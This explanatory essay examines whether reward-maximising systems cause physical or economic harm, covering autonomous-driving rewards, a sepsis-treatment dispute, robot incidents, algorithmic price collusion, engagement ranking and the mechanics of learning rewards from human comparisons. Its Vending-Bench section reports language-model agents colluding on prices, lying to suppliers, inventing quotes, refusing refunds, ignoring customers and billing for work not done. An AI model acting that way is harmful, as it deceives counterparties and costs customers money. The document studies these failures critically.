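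A low penalty can also be practical, because a car that loses too much for each crash early in training may learn that the best policy is never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves. They also suggest pricing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020, so a crash with a 1 per cent chance of killing someone would cost $116,000 before any repairs.

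The reward functions in 13 of the 19 papers scored the style of driving as well as its results. One deducted points for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

None of this shows that a car learned to drive dangerously because of its reward. Knox's group found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the behaviour the papers described, and the audit covered research projects, not software in cars on sale.

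The parked-car test relies on people judging which of two trips is better, the same kind of judgement that RLHF collects. Knox and colleagues mention learning a reward from such judgements, but warn against trusting the learned reward blindly in a car, because nobody has a correct reward to check it against. They recommend applying the same tests to learned rewards.

### The AI Clinician

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but the best doses are uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to look for better doses.

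The AI Clinician learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston and never treated anyone. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour blocks and assigned the patient's condition in each block to one of 750 states. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible treatments. The researchers used the records to estimate how patients in each state tended to change after each treatment, then calculated the policy with the highest expected return under those estimates. The reward was 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

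The team estimated that the policy would get better results than the doctors had. In a separate set of patients, mortality was lowest when the doctors' doses matched the policy's.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed something odd in the published results. In most of the 500 runs, a policy of giving no drugs at all also scored higher than the doctors. They blamed the method of scoring, *importance sampling*, which estimates the value of a new policy $\pi$ from patients whom doctors treated under their own policy $\mu$:

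$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

$R_i$ is the outcome for patient $i$. The weight $w_i$ is large if the new policy would probably have chosen the treatments the patient received, and zero if the patient received any treatment the policy would never have chosen.

Suppose there are 100 patients. Eighty are mildly ill, get no drugs, and 4 of them die. Twenty are gravely ill, get drugs, and 10 of them die. The doctors' survival rate is 86 per cent. A policy of never giving drugs agrees with what the doctors did only for the mildly ill, so its survival rate is estimated from those 80 patients alone and comes out at 95 per cent. No one can tell from the records how many of the gravely ill would have survived without drugs.

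In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues accepted this explanation for the no-drug policy but denied that it explained their own result. They argued that the AI Clinician was clearly not just leaving patients alone, because it gave more vasopressors than the doctors on average.

That answers only part of the objection. In the example, a policy that gave the gravely ill a different dose from the doctors' would also score 95 per cent, because it would match none of those patients' records. By Jeter's account, Komorowski's group generated 500 candidate policies and kept the one with the highest estimate. This selection method could favour a policy that happened to disagree with the doctors about patients who died. The group saw no sign of this in their policy, but they agreed that little can be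 inferred where the policy and the doctors differ.

Jeter and colleagues also built their own version from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during several hours when blood pressure was below the recommended minimum. This was a different model from the one Komorowski's group built, trained on different patients, and Komorowski's group objected to drawing conclusions from one hand-picked case. The patient's own doctors had also left the pressure very low for more than ten hours with little extra medication, which suggests that the case was unusual.

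The two groups also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues thought it should have included short-term goals such as normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that survival is what matters to patients, and that treatments which improve short-term measurements can reduce long-term survival. Komorowski and colleagues seem to have the better argument, because blood pressure is a proxy and survival is much closer to the true objective, though it leaves out harms such as lasting kidney damage. If the advice was dangerous, sparse data and a misleading estimate are more likely causes than the reward, so the case is poor evidence that a bad reward causes harm.

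The designers limited the policy to treatments that doctors had given fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of patients had received the treatment the policy recommended. In the other 237, there were few similar cases to judge the advice by. Patients whose doses matched the advice had low mortality, but they may have been easier to treat, so this doesn't show that the advice was good. A trial that assigned treatments at random could test that, but Komorowski's group wrote in 2019 that the system was nowhere near ready for use on patients.

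Researchers have since worked on the scoring problem and on how doctors respond to such advice. Yu and Huang (2023) still described a "severe evaluation challenge" in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, and proposed a reward that combines causes of death with indicators from treatment guidelines. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* found that doctors gave neither treatment about 25 per cent of the time, and that all of its learned policies did so less often. This is evidence against the worry that these systems generally learn to withhold care, but it doesn't show that the extra treatment would help.

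*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested the effect of the AI Clinician's advice on doctors in 24 patient scenarios. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared critical care physicians' treatment choices for patient cases with experts' ratings. Both studies used test cases, so a bad choice could not harm a patient.

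### Robots that hit people or break

Robots have hurt people. In June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a kindergarten boy in the stomach during a martial-arts show at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reported that the robot was a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, and that the boy had leaned in close while it performed a spinning kick. He reportedly escaped serious injury. In March, a G1 injured another child when it swung its arm during a dance routine.

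Lim describes these shows as displays of programmed moves. Prada (2026) reported in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". The kick was part of the act, and the robot did not react to the child in its way.

Reinforcement learning may have contributed, since engineers often use it to teach humanoids to balance and copy movements. A reward for copying a kick accurately would probably not account for bystanders. But to blame the reward, an investigator would need evidence that the robot had learned to carry on because stopping would have reduced its reward, since a robot that simply replays a kick would hit the boy whatever its reward was.

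The same difficulty arises when a robot damages itself. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Chinese robot that slammed into a wall while training for a competition, then fell on its back in a shower of sparks. "Training" may only mean practising, and we can't tell from the collision alone what the robot's controller had learned, or from what reward.

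Robotics papers show the link between rewards and damage more clearly, because they list the rewards. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) added a penalty for high knee torque to its hand-written reward. Without this penalty, a robot might learn a way of running that wins matches in a simulator but would damage a real machine's knees. The penalty shows that the designers took this danger seriously, but it doesn't establish that any robot's knees broke.

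*Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes training a small four-legged robot, Minitaur, in the real world, where falling could quickly damage it. The designers deducted points for tilting too far and for folding the front legs under the body, both common ways to fail. Falling also stopped the robot from moving forward, so this kind of damage came from failing to earn reward, not from maximising it.

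Simulation makes it easier to isolate the effect of an incomplete reward. *OopsieVerse* (2026) measures the damage that simulated robots do to household objects. For a task in which a robot had to place a plate, the researchers trained one policy on the task reward alone and another on the task reward minus a penalty proportional to any damage. The first policy almost never completed the task safely, while the second did so more than 80 per cent of the time.

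A "safe completion" requires the robot to finish the job without causing damage, so the near-zero figure doesn't mean that the robot broke something on almost every attempt. Even so, the only deliberate change was to the reward, and it made a very large difference. The remedy did not involve human feedback, but it did require a simulator that could detect the damage, which would be hard to do in a real kitchen.

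Software that maximises a score can also exploit real hardware without harming anything. Dharna's collection recounts an experiment in which a search algorithm arranged electronic components to produce a steady signal at 25 kHz. The algorithm maximised a score through simulated evolution, not reinforcement learning. It produced a circuit that worked as a radio and amplified signals from computers in the laboratory. Dharna and colleagues conclude that anything in the surroundings that affects the score can become part of the solution. People could presumably become part of it too.

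### Why are there no documented injuries?

One explanation is that few learned policies have been used where they could hurt anyone. Whittlestone and colleagues wrote in 2021 that reinforcement learning works best with a well-defined environment, a clear reward, and plenty of data and computing power, and that real tasks rarely offer all four. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022) cited real uses, but one of its main examples was compressing YouTube videos, which is unlikely to injure anyone.

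This explanation fits the sepsis research well, since doctors have tried the advice on hypothetical scenarios. It is less convincing for robots in 2026, when humanoids perform close enough to children that a kick could hit them.

Engineers can also limit what a machine does, whatever its reward. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies, most of which concerned physical safety, including collision avoidance, joints that yield on contact, and ways to cope with falls. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) described a humanoid from Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes around the corner. Such measures could prevent an injury without correcting a faulty reward, and people would then have little reason to look for the fault. The accidents with the G1 show that such protection is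 not universal, and Sárosi also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

Testing before release probably removes the most obvious failures. All eight research groups that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their driving rewards said they had adjusted them by trial and error until the car behaved acceptably. This process would have caught a car that drove in circles or aimed at pedestrians. However, a reward that works in the designer's tests may fail elsewhere, and Knox's group suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the agents they used to adjust the reward. Whittlestone and colleagues add that as simulators improve, companies will be able to do more training in private, so the public may see fewer warning signs before a system reaches the real world.

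Poor reporting is harder to assess, because unrecognised cases leave no record. To trace an injury to a reward, an investigator needs the reward function, a log of what the machine did, and an estimate of what a safer action would have earned. News reports about robots seldom include them. Even among the ten driving papers that Knox's group examined closely, only one fully described the reward, how later rewards were discounted, when a run ended and how long each step lasted. The group had to write to the researchers for the missing details.

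Testing and built-in limits probably prevent some injuries, and no one can say how many other injuries have gone unexplained. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that reward maximisation is physically safe.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI proposes that developers publish *Reward Reports*, which would describe what a system optimises and whom it may affect, and log any changes after its release. With such a report and the robot's records, an investigator could apply Knox's test to a real accident and check whether the robot would have received less reward by stopping.

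## Has reward maximisation caused economic harm?

The evidence for economic harm is stronger than the evidence for physical harm. In simulations, pricing programs that maximise profit have learned to overcharge customers. Margins at German petrol stations also rose after competing stations adopted pricing software, but the researchers who found this could not tell whether the software used reinforcement learning. In both cases the sellers gained at their customers' expense, so the harm is an externality rather than a mistake in the reward.

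### How pricing programs learned to overcharge

When two shops sell similar products, each can win customers by undercutting the other. Prices fall to what economists call the competitive price, where neither shop would gain from another cut. Both shops would earn more at the monopoly price, which maximises their combined profit, but at that price each could gain by undercutting the other again. Cartels prevent this by agreeing not to undercut, but competition law usually forbids such agreements.

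Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could keep prices high without an agreement. They simulated a market with two identical sellers, where each unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price was about 1.92. In every period, the two sellers' programs simultaneously set one of 15 prices each, and each program's reward was its own profit. The programs started with no information about the market, could not send messages, and were not instructed to cooperate.

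Both programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an entry for every action it could take in every situation. Here the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 entries. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the seller's total future profit if it charges price $a$ in situation $s$. After every period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

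$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the profit from that period, $s'$ is the new situation and $\gamma = 0.95$ discounts later profits. The learning rate $\alpha$, which was 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest entry. After a million periods, about 2 per cent of their choices were still random.

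The table shows what typically happened when both sellers were charging 1.78 and seller A cut its price to 1.58. When the two sellers settled on the same price, it was most often 1.78. The profits follow from the paper's demand formula.

| | A's price | B's price | A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 |
| A cuts its price | 1.58 | 1.78 | 0.355 |
| Next period | 1.55 | 1.54 | 0.25 |
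| About 5 to 7 periods later | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 |

A gains 0.03 in the period of the cut and loses 0.07 in the next. To see how A learns this, imagine that its table overrates the cut at 6.60. Keeping the price at 1.78 for ever is worth 0.323 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 6.46, so A tries the cut. If the best entry in the new situation is 6.20, because B is about to respond, the update gives

$$0.85\times 6.60+0.15\times(0.355+0.95\times 6.20)=6.55.$$

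Each further attempt brings the entry closer to about 6.25. Once it drops below 6.46, A stops cutting.

B's response works as a punishment, although nobody programmed B to punish. B has probably just learned that a low price earns more after A cuts its price, because A tends to price low in the next period too.

Calvano and colleagues measured how far the sellers had moved from competition towards monopoly:

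$$\Delta=\frac{\bar r-r^N}{r^M-r^N}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average profit per seller after learning, $r^N$ is the profit at the competitive price, and $r^M$ is the profit at the monopoly price. $\Delta$ is 0 under full competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. At a shared price of 1.78, $\Delta$ is about 0.87, and customers pay roughly a fifth more than the competitive price.

The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, and average $\Delta$ was always between 70 and 90 per cent. In their main experiment it was 85 per cent with two sellers, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. In older laboratory experiments with people, groups of four or more almost never colluded without talking to each other. The programs also colluded, at somewhat lower levels, when the sellers had very different costs and when demand changed randomly.

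Two further tests suggest that the threat of retaliation kept prices up. When the programs could not remember past prices, and so could not respond to a cut, they priced close to the competitive level. When the researchers forced one trained program to undercut, it made less profit overall in over 95 per cent of cases.

With middling settings, the programs took about 850,000 periods on average to settle. At one price change a minute that is 19 months, and at one a day it is more than 2,300 years. Prices began to rise much earlier, but a real shop could not let a program choose prices at random for months, so the owner would have to train the program in a simulator first.

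### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for a similar effect in Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. They had no list of the stations that bought it, so they looked for abrupt changes in how a station set its prices, such as adjusting them more times per day and reacting faster to a rival. Most of these changes came around the time the software reached the market.

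Comparing stations that bought the software with those that didn't could mislead, because a station may buy it when local conditions are already changing. The researchers therefore used each brand headquarters' decision to adopt the software to predict whether its stations would, since the headquarters' decision should depend less on the local market.

Margins rose after petrol stations adopted the pricing software, but only at stations with competitors nearby. A 2020 working-paper version by Assad and colleagues looked separately at areas with exactly two stations. Margins there did not change if only one station adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent if both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that would add about €1.10 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

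Better forecasting or lower costs don't easily explain this pattern, because they should have helped an isolated station too. Assad and colleagues also found that margins in the two-station areas took about a year to rise, which is consistent with the programs slowly learning not to undercut each other.

But the researchers could not see the software. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites earlier theoretical work in which simple pricing rules can raise prices in a competitive market without any learning. For example, if a station automatically matches any price cut within minutes, its rival has little reason to cut prices. A programmer could write that rule in a line of code, with no reward to maximise. The study is good evidence that pricing software can cost drivers money, but much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning was responsible.

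### Do the simulated sellers really collude?

The main objection to the simulations is that the programs may have kept prices high by mistake. *Learning to Charge More* calls collusion *genuine* when sellers avoid cutting prices because a cut would bring retaliation, and *spurious* when the programs have failed to discover that a cut would be profitable. Abada and Lambin (2023) attributed the apparent collusion to imperfect exploration.

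If they are right, the sellers are not an example of harm from reward maximisation, because the sellers failed to maximise their reward. Better training would then lower prices, just as a better search would have helped the language models in the miniature boat race.

Calvano and colleagues had anticipated the objection and compared each trained program's strategy with the best one it could have used against its rival. In about half of the markets in the main experiment, both programs were using their best possible strategy against each other. In the rest they usually came close, and across all the settings the average loss from imperfect play was at most 1.2 per cent. Together with the evidence of retaliation, these results make a strong case that the collusion in these simulations was mostly genuine. However, the calculation assumes that the rival has stopped learning, and a real competitor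 might continue to learn.

*Learning to Charge More* adds a mathematical result for Q-learning programs that experiment for a limited time, with any number of sellers and any finite list of prices. It gives conditions under which prices above the competitive level persist, and a minimum probability that they emerge. The sellers can remain locked into those prices once experimentation ends.

Customers pay the same whether the collusion is genuine or spurious, but the remedy depends on the cause. More exploration could correct the learning mistake behind spurious collusion, whereas it might help algorithms that genuinely collude find a more profitable arrangement.

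It is less clear whether real sellers resemble the simulated ones. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that most of these experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that it is especially common in commercial pricing. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that the simulated sellers are usually nearly identical and compete in a very simple market, while real firms use different software, update it at different times and have different information. Calvano's group varied the sellers' costs, but both sellers still used the same learning method.

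### Trading programs and language models

Investors in financial markets can collude in a different way. An investor who knows that a share is undervalued can profit by buying it, but heavy buying pushes the price up and reveals that information to others. Several investors with the same information would earn more in total if they all bought cautiously.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated such investors with Q-learning programs whose reward was trading profit. The programs learned to avoid aggressive trading in two ways. When there was little random trading by others, they responded to signs of aggressive trading by trading aggressively in return, which made such trading unprofitable. When there was a lot, an aggressive trade sometimes lost money through bad luck, and the programs avoided such trades from then on.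 Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence", which corresponds closely to genuine collusion, and the second "artificial stupidity", which corresponds closely to spurious collusion.

Both mechanisms raised the programs' profits at the expense of other traders. They also made prices less informative, which could harm those who never traded with the programs, such as a company trying to raise money at a fair price. These results come from a simulation and do not show that any bank's trading software behaves this way.

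*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that Q-learning sellers need long training and may be exploitable by competitors, whereas a language model can start from written instructions. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer ran the first experiments on pricing by language models, published as *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). They told models to seek long-run profit and let them set prices against each other. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although none of the instructions asked for collusion. Small changes in the wording of the instructions substantially affected how high prices went.

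Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models as sellers and also found prices above the competitive level. One model kept prices there with either one or two rivals. In these experiments the researchers put the profit goal in the instructions and did not train the models on profit, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of a training reward. They show that a capable system may overcharge when someone asks it to make money, which makes collusion easier to produce than Calvano's experiments suggest.

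### Ranking posts by engagement

Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a person sees, are the most widely used systems in this debate, but not all of them use reinforcement learning. Many predict how likely a person is to click on each item, then show the items with the highest chance of a click. A reinforcement learning system can also be trained to increase later clicks, so it might show something people are unlikely to click on today because it makes them return more often tomorrow. Russell's worry that recommenders change people to make them more predictable applies most directly to reinforcement learning systems.

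YouTube has used the second kind. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes a recommender, tested on live traffic, that learned from a reward based on what users did over the following 4 to 10 hours. Facebook is also known to have used reinforcement learning for notifications, but most companies say little about how their current systems learn.

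Twitter, now called X, published much of its ranking code in 2023. A neural network estimated how likely a reader was to like a post, reply to it or respond in other ways, and the post's ranking score was a weighted sum of these probabilities. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 likes. A pleasant post that 10 per cent of readers would like and 0.5 per cent would reply to would score about 0.12. An irritating post that 2 per cent would like and 2 per cent would reply to would score 0.28, so Twitter would rank it higher.

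The network learned from past responses to predict which posts people would engage with. It did not learn by trial and error how to maximise engagement over time, so this was not reinforcement learning in the usual sense. But the ranking maximised a proxy, and it can show what goes wrong when the proxy is engagement.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's ranking. In February 2023, about 800 users installed a browser extension that collected posts from two versions of their timeline, one ranked by Twitter and one showing the newest posts from accounts they followed. The users then rated the posts without having to guess which version each came from.

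Of the political posts that Twitter's ranking selected, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent expressed hostility towards the other political side. For political posts in the chronological timeline, the figures were 52 and 38 per cent. Users slightly preferred the posts in Twitter's ranking overall, but not the political ones.

For each post, the researchers also asked users whether they wanted to see others like it, and built a third timeline that ranked the same posts by the answers. This timeline contained less anger and hostility, but it also showed people less from the other political side, which could reinforce echo chambers. Some of the reduction in hostility may therefore have come from hiding opponents' posts. Users who enjoy seeing other people insulted could also still ask for more posts of that kind.

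The researchers made this third timeline by reranking posts they had already collected. They did not test it over weeks of use, so the audit cannot show whether people would stay on the site or whether writers would change what they post. The result still supports part of the case for human feedback, because asking people what they wanted gave a different answer from counting what they responded to.

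The losses here are only loosely economic. Users spent time on political posts they did not want, and other people were the targets of the hostility. The company may have gained from both, since it earned most of its money from advertising.

### Simulated businesses

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives language models a simulated business and measures how much money they make. Its *Vending-Bench 2* starts each model with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. For one simulated year, the model finds suppliers by email, negotiates, sets prices and deals with complaints. Another version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several models' machines at the same location and lets the models email each other.

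In the first version of the test, the main problem was competence. Every model tested in *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) failed in some runs, for example because it forgot orders or misread delivery dates. Newer models run the business much better, and their conduct is now the more interesting result.

In one arena game in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that no vending machine operator should sell drinks for less than $2.15. All the operators were paying $1.50 a bottle. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus matched the new price, and Sol then asked the simulated management to penalise Opus for breaking the agreement. Sizov (2026) reported the episode in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, a Ukrainian news article.

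Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares several models, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds the refund figures. The balances below are averages from games where each model ran its business alone. The reports of collusion come from the arena.

| Model | Final balance | Dealings with rivals | Dealings with suppliers and customers |
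|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No lies reported | No lies reported |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Did not collude | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games | Invented rival quotes and paid $8.54 in refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to rivals but did not collude | Lied to suppliers and refused most refunds |
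| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a price floor, then broke it | Paid $655 in refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about 30 times | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

The most profitable model never lied, so a high score did not require dishonesty. GPT-5.6 Sol also beat Opus 5 in the arena despite paying far more in refunds. Among Anthropic's Claude models, though, those that colluded less have tended to earn less. Opus 5.5 made about $1,900 less than Opus 5, and *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often and performed worse than earlier models. A few runs of each model cannot show that colluding less caused the lower earnings, because the models differ in many ways.

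Newer models have not always behaved better than earlier ones. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, released after Opus 4.8, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

None of this is direct evidence about reward maximisation in training. In Vending-Bench 2, the model pursues profit because its instructions say it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". Andon Labs reads the balance as a score at the end, and the balance does not change the model's policy during the game. Earlier reinforcement learning may have made these models more persistent in pursuing whatever goal they are given, but the test cannot separate that effect from the effects of the rest of their training.

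It does show how an incomplete objective works when it is given in words. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring customers' emails would save money, since there was no clear penalty for it. Its instructions left out the customers, just as the cleaning robot's reward left out the floor. However, Opus had a great deal of other knowledge to draw on. According to TechRepublic, it recognised that price-fixing might break the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, and later moved towards similar schemes anyway.

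Simulated customers bore most of the cost. Futurism reported that bottled water rose to $3 when an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, organised a cartel. The operator would have profited, but a competition authority could have found evidence of the agreement in the emails. Calvano and colleagues note that competition law typically targets explicit agreements. Their Q-learning programs left no agreement to find, so the owner of such a program could keep the extra profit with much less legal risk.

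Pressure to avoid a loss may make such conduct more likely. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by AI agents, many of which went bankrupt. Agents in financial trouble often turned to harmful ways of recovering their losses, including dealings on the dark web.

In tests with real money, the operators have mostly been the ones to lose. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* let three leading models run 15 real online businesses, each with $1,000 to start. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every business had lost money by the end of that time. The best performer, GPT-6.2 Astra, made no sales and lost an average of $89 per business. In a similar test, described in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), one agent billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done,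 though the company cancelled the invoices immediately. The operators in both tests lost money because their agents tried to make a profit and failed, unlike the simulated cartels, which did harm by succeeding.

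## How does human feedback replace a hand-written reward, and what does it add?

A designer who writes a reward by hand has to decide in advance what to reward and how much. RLHF instead infers a reward that would explain people's choices. Whether this reduces harm depends on what people notice when they choose and how much of their judgement the inferred reward captures.

### The 2017 algorithm

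*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of learning a goal from comparisons to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. Most later work follows the version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained neural networks on tasks such as Atari games. Training can take thousands of hours of play, too much to score by hand, so people judged a small sample and a reward model scored the rest.

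The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in a simulator, following its current policy.
2. The program picks two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls them equally good, or says that they can't compare them.
3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons collected so far.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to earn more of the predicted reward. The new policy then produces new clips.

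The steps run at the same time, so the agent never waits for an answer. Contractors spent three to five seconds on each comparison and 30 minutes to five hours on a whole task. They judged less than 1 per cent of what the agent did. Christiano and colleagues put the cost for an Atari game at about $36 for labour, at the US minimum wage, and $25 for computing.

The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons of clips than consistent scores. Clips also worked better than still images. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on, so the researchers chose the shortest length that avoided this.

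The reward model was usually an average of three networks, each trained on a different sample of the comparisons. The program showed people the pairs on which the networks disagreed most, because the answers about those pairs should be the most informative. But in some tasks this worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

### From choices to a reward

To turn choices into numbers, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Let $\hat R(c)$ be the sum of the predicted rewards over a clip $c$. The probability that a person prefers clip $c_1$ to clip $c_2$ is then

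$$\hat P(c_1\succ c_2)=\frac{e^{\hat R(c_1)}}{e^{\hat R(c_1)}+e^{\hat R(c_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[\hat R(c_1)-\hat R(c_2)]}}.$$

If the totals are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as the gap grows. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins.

Training the reward model means finding the rewards that minimise the loss

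$$\text{loss}=-\sum\left[\mu_1\ln \hat P(c_1\succ c_2)+\mu_2\ln \hat P(c_2\succ c_1)\right],$$

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. If the person chose the first clip, $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0. If they chose the second, the values swap, and for a tie both are 0.5. The loss is high when the reward model gave a low probability to the choice that the person made.

Suppose ten people compare a clip of a slow robot that spares a vase with a clip of a fast robot that breaks it, and nine prefer the slow one. If the reward model gives both clips the same total, the loss is 6.9. If it puts the slow robot 5 points ahead, the loss is 5.1, because the predicted probability of preferring the slow robot is then close to 1 and one person disagreed. The loss is lowest, at 3.3, when the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2 points, which makes that probability exactly nine in ten. Minimising the loss therefore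 makes the reward model score the slow robot higher without anyone writing a rule about vases.

The two clips differ both in speed and in what happens to the vase, so this pair alone doesn't show which difference people cared about. Other pairs can separate the two effects. If three people in four prefer the fast robot when there is no vase, speed adds ln 3, or about 1.1 points, to the reward. Breaking the vase must then lower the reward by about 3.3 points to explain the first result, assuming that the two effects add up. A robot trained on this reward would break the vase only if doing so gained it more than 3.3 points elsewhere.

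This improves on the reward that ignored the floorboards, but the penalty of 3.3 depends on how consistently people chose, not on how much harm the robot did. If nine in ten people would spare a £10 vase and nine in ten would spare a £10,000 one, breaking either vase carries the same penalty. People probably agree more when more is at stake, which would help, but the penalty still reflects only that agreement.

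Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because raters make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. On that assumption, the original nine-to-one split implies a larger reward gap of ln 17, or about 2.8, because some of the disagreement is attributed to carelessness.

### Why comparisons can leave the best policy undecided

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two clips' total rewards. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step therefore doesn't change its predictions when the clips are equally long, but it can change what the agent does.

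Frye and Feige (2019) show in *PARENTING* how this can cause harm. In their example, the quickest way for an agent to reach its goal is to push a box into a corner, where the box stays stuck for good. Here is a version with shorter paths, in which the agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for doing damage. It can reach the goal in three steps if it does damage, or in six steps without doing any.

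| | Three steps, with damage | Six steps, no damage |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 1 |
| After subtracting 1 point per step | −3 | −5 |

With the original reward, the agent takes the safe path. Subtracting one point per step makes it take the harmful path instead, because the safe path is longer and loses more points. In this case, subtracting anything more than a third of a point per step has the same effect. But any two clips of the same length lose the same number of points, so the difference between their total rewards does not change. People's comparisons of these clips therefore fit both rewards equally well and cannot show which is right.

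Adding points to the reward for every step can lead an agent to avoid finishing its task. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) considers a task where the agent loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal. If the learned reward instead gives it a point for each step, the agent scores highest by never reaching the goal.

Christiano and colleagues dealt with this partly by making every run the same length, so a simulated robot's run no longer ended early if it fell over. If both robots in the example had to continue for ten steps, each would lose 10 points and the safe path would still score higher. They also shifted the predicted rewards to average zero. Frye and Feige object that fixing the average selects one reward, but not necessarily the right one. A designer might have to adjust it by trial and error for each new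 task, and some of the trials could be dangerous.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a more direct solution, which is to treat a finished run as if it continued with a reward of 0 at every step. Comparing a robot that has finished with one that is still moving then gives information about what a step is worth.

Adding a second batch of comparisons, in which one run ended sooner than the other, made a large difference in a 2022 study by Knox and colleagues. People in the study compared runs of a delivery van moving around a grid. With only the first batch, the usual method produced a policy worse than moving at random. With enough data from both batches, it found policies close to the best possible.

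Frye and Feige train the policy directly to choose the actions people prefer. They don't learn a reward, so they avoid the problem of a constant shifting it.

### The version for language models

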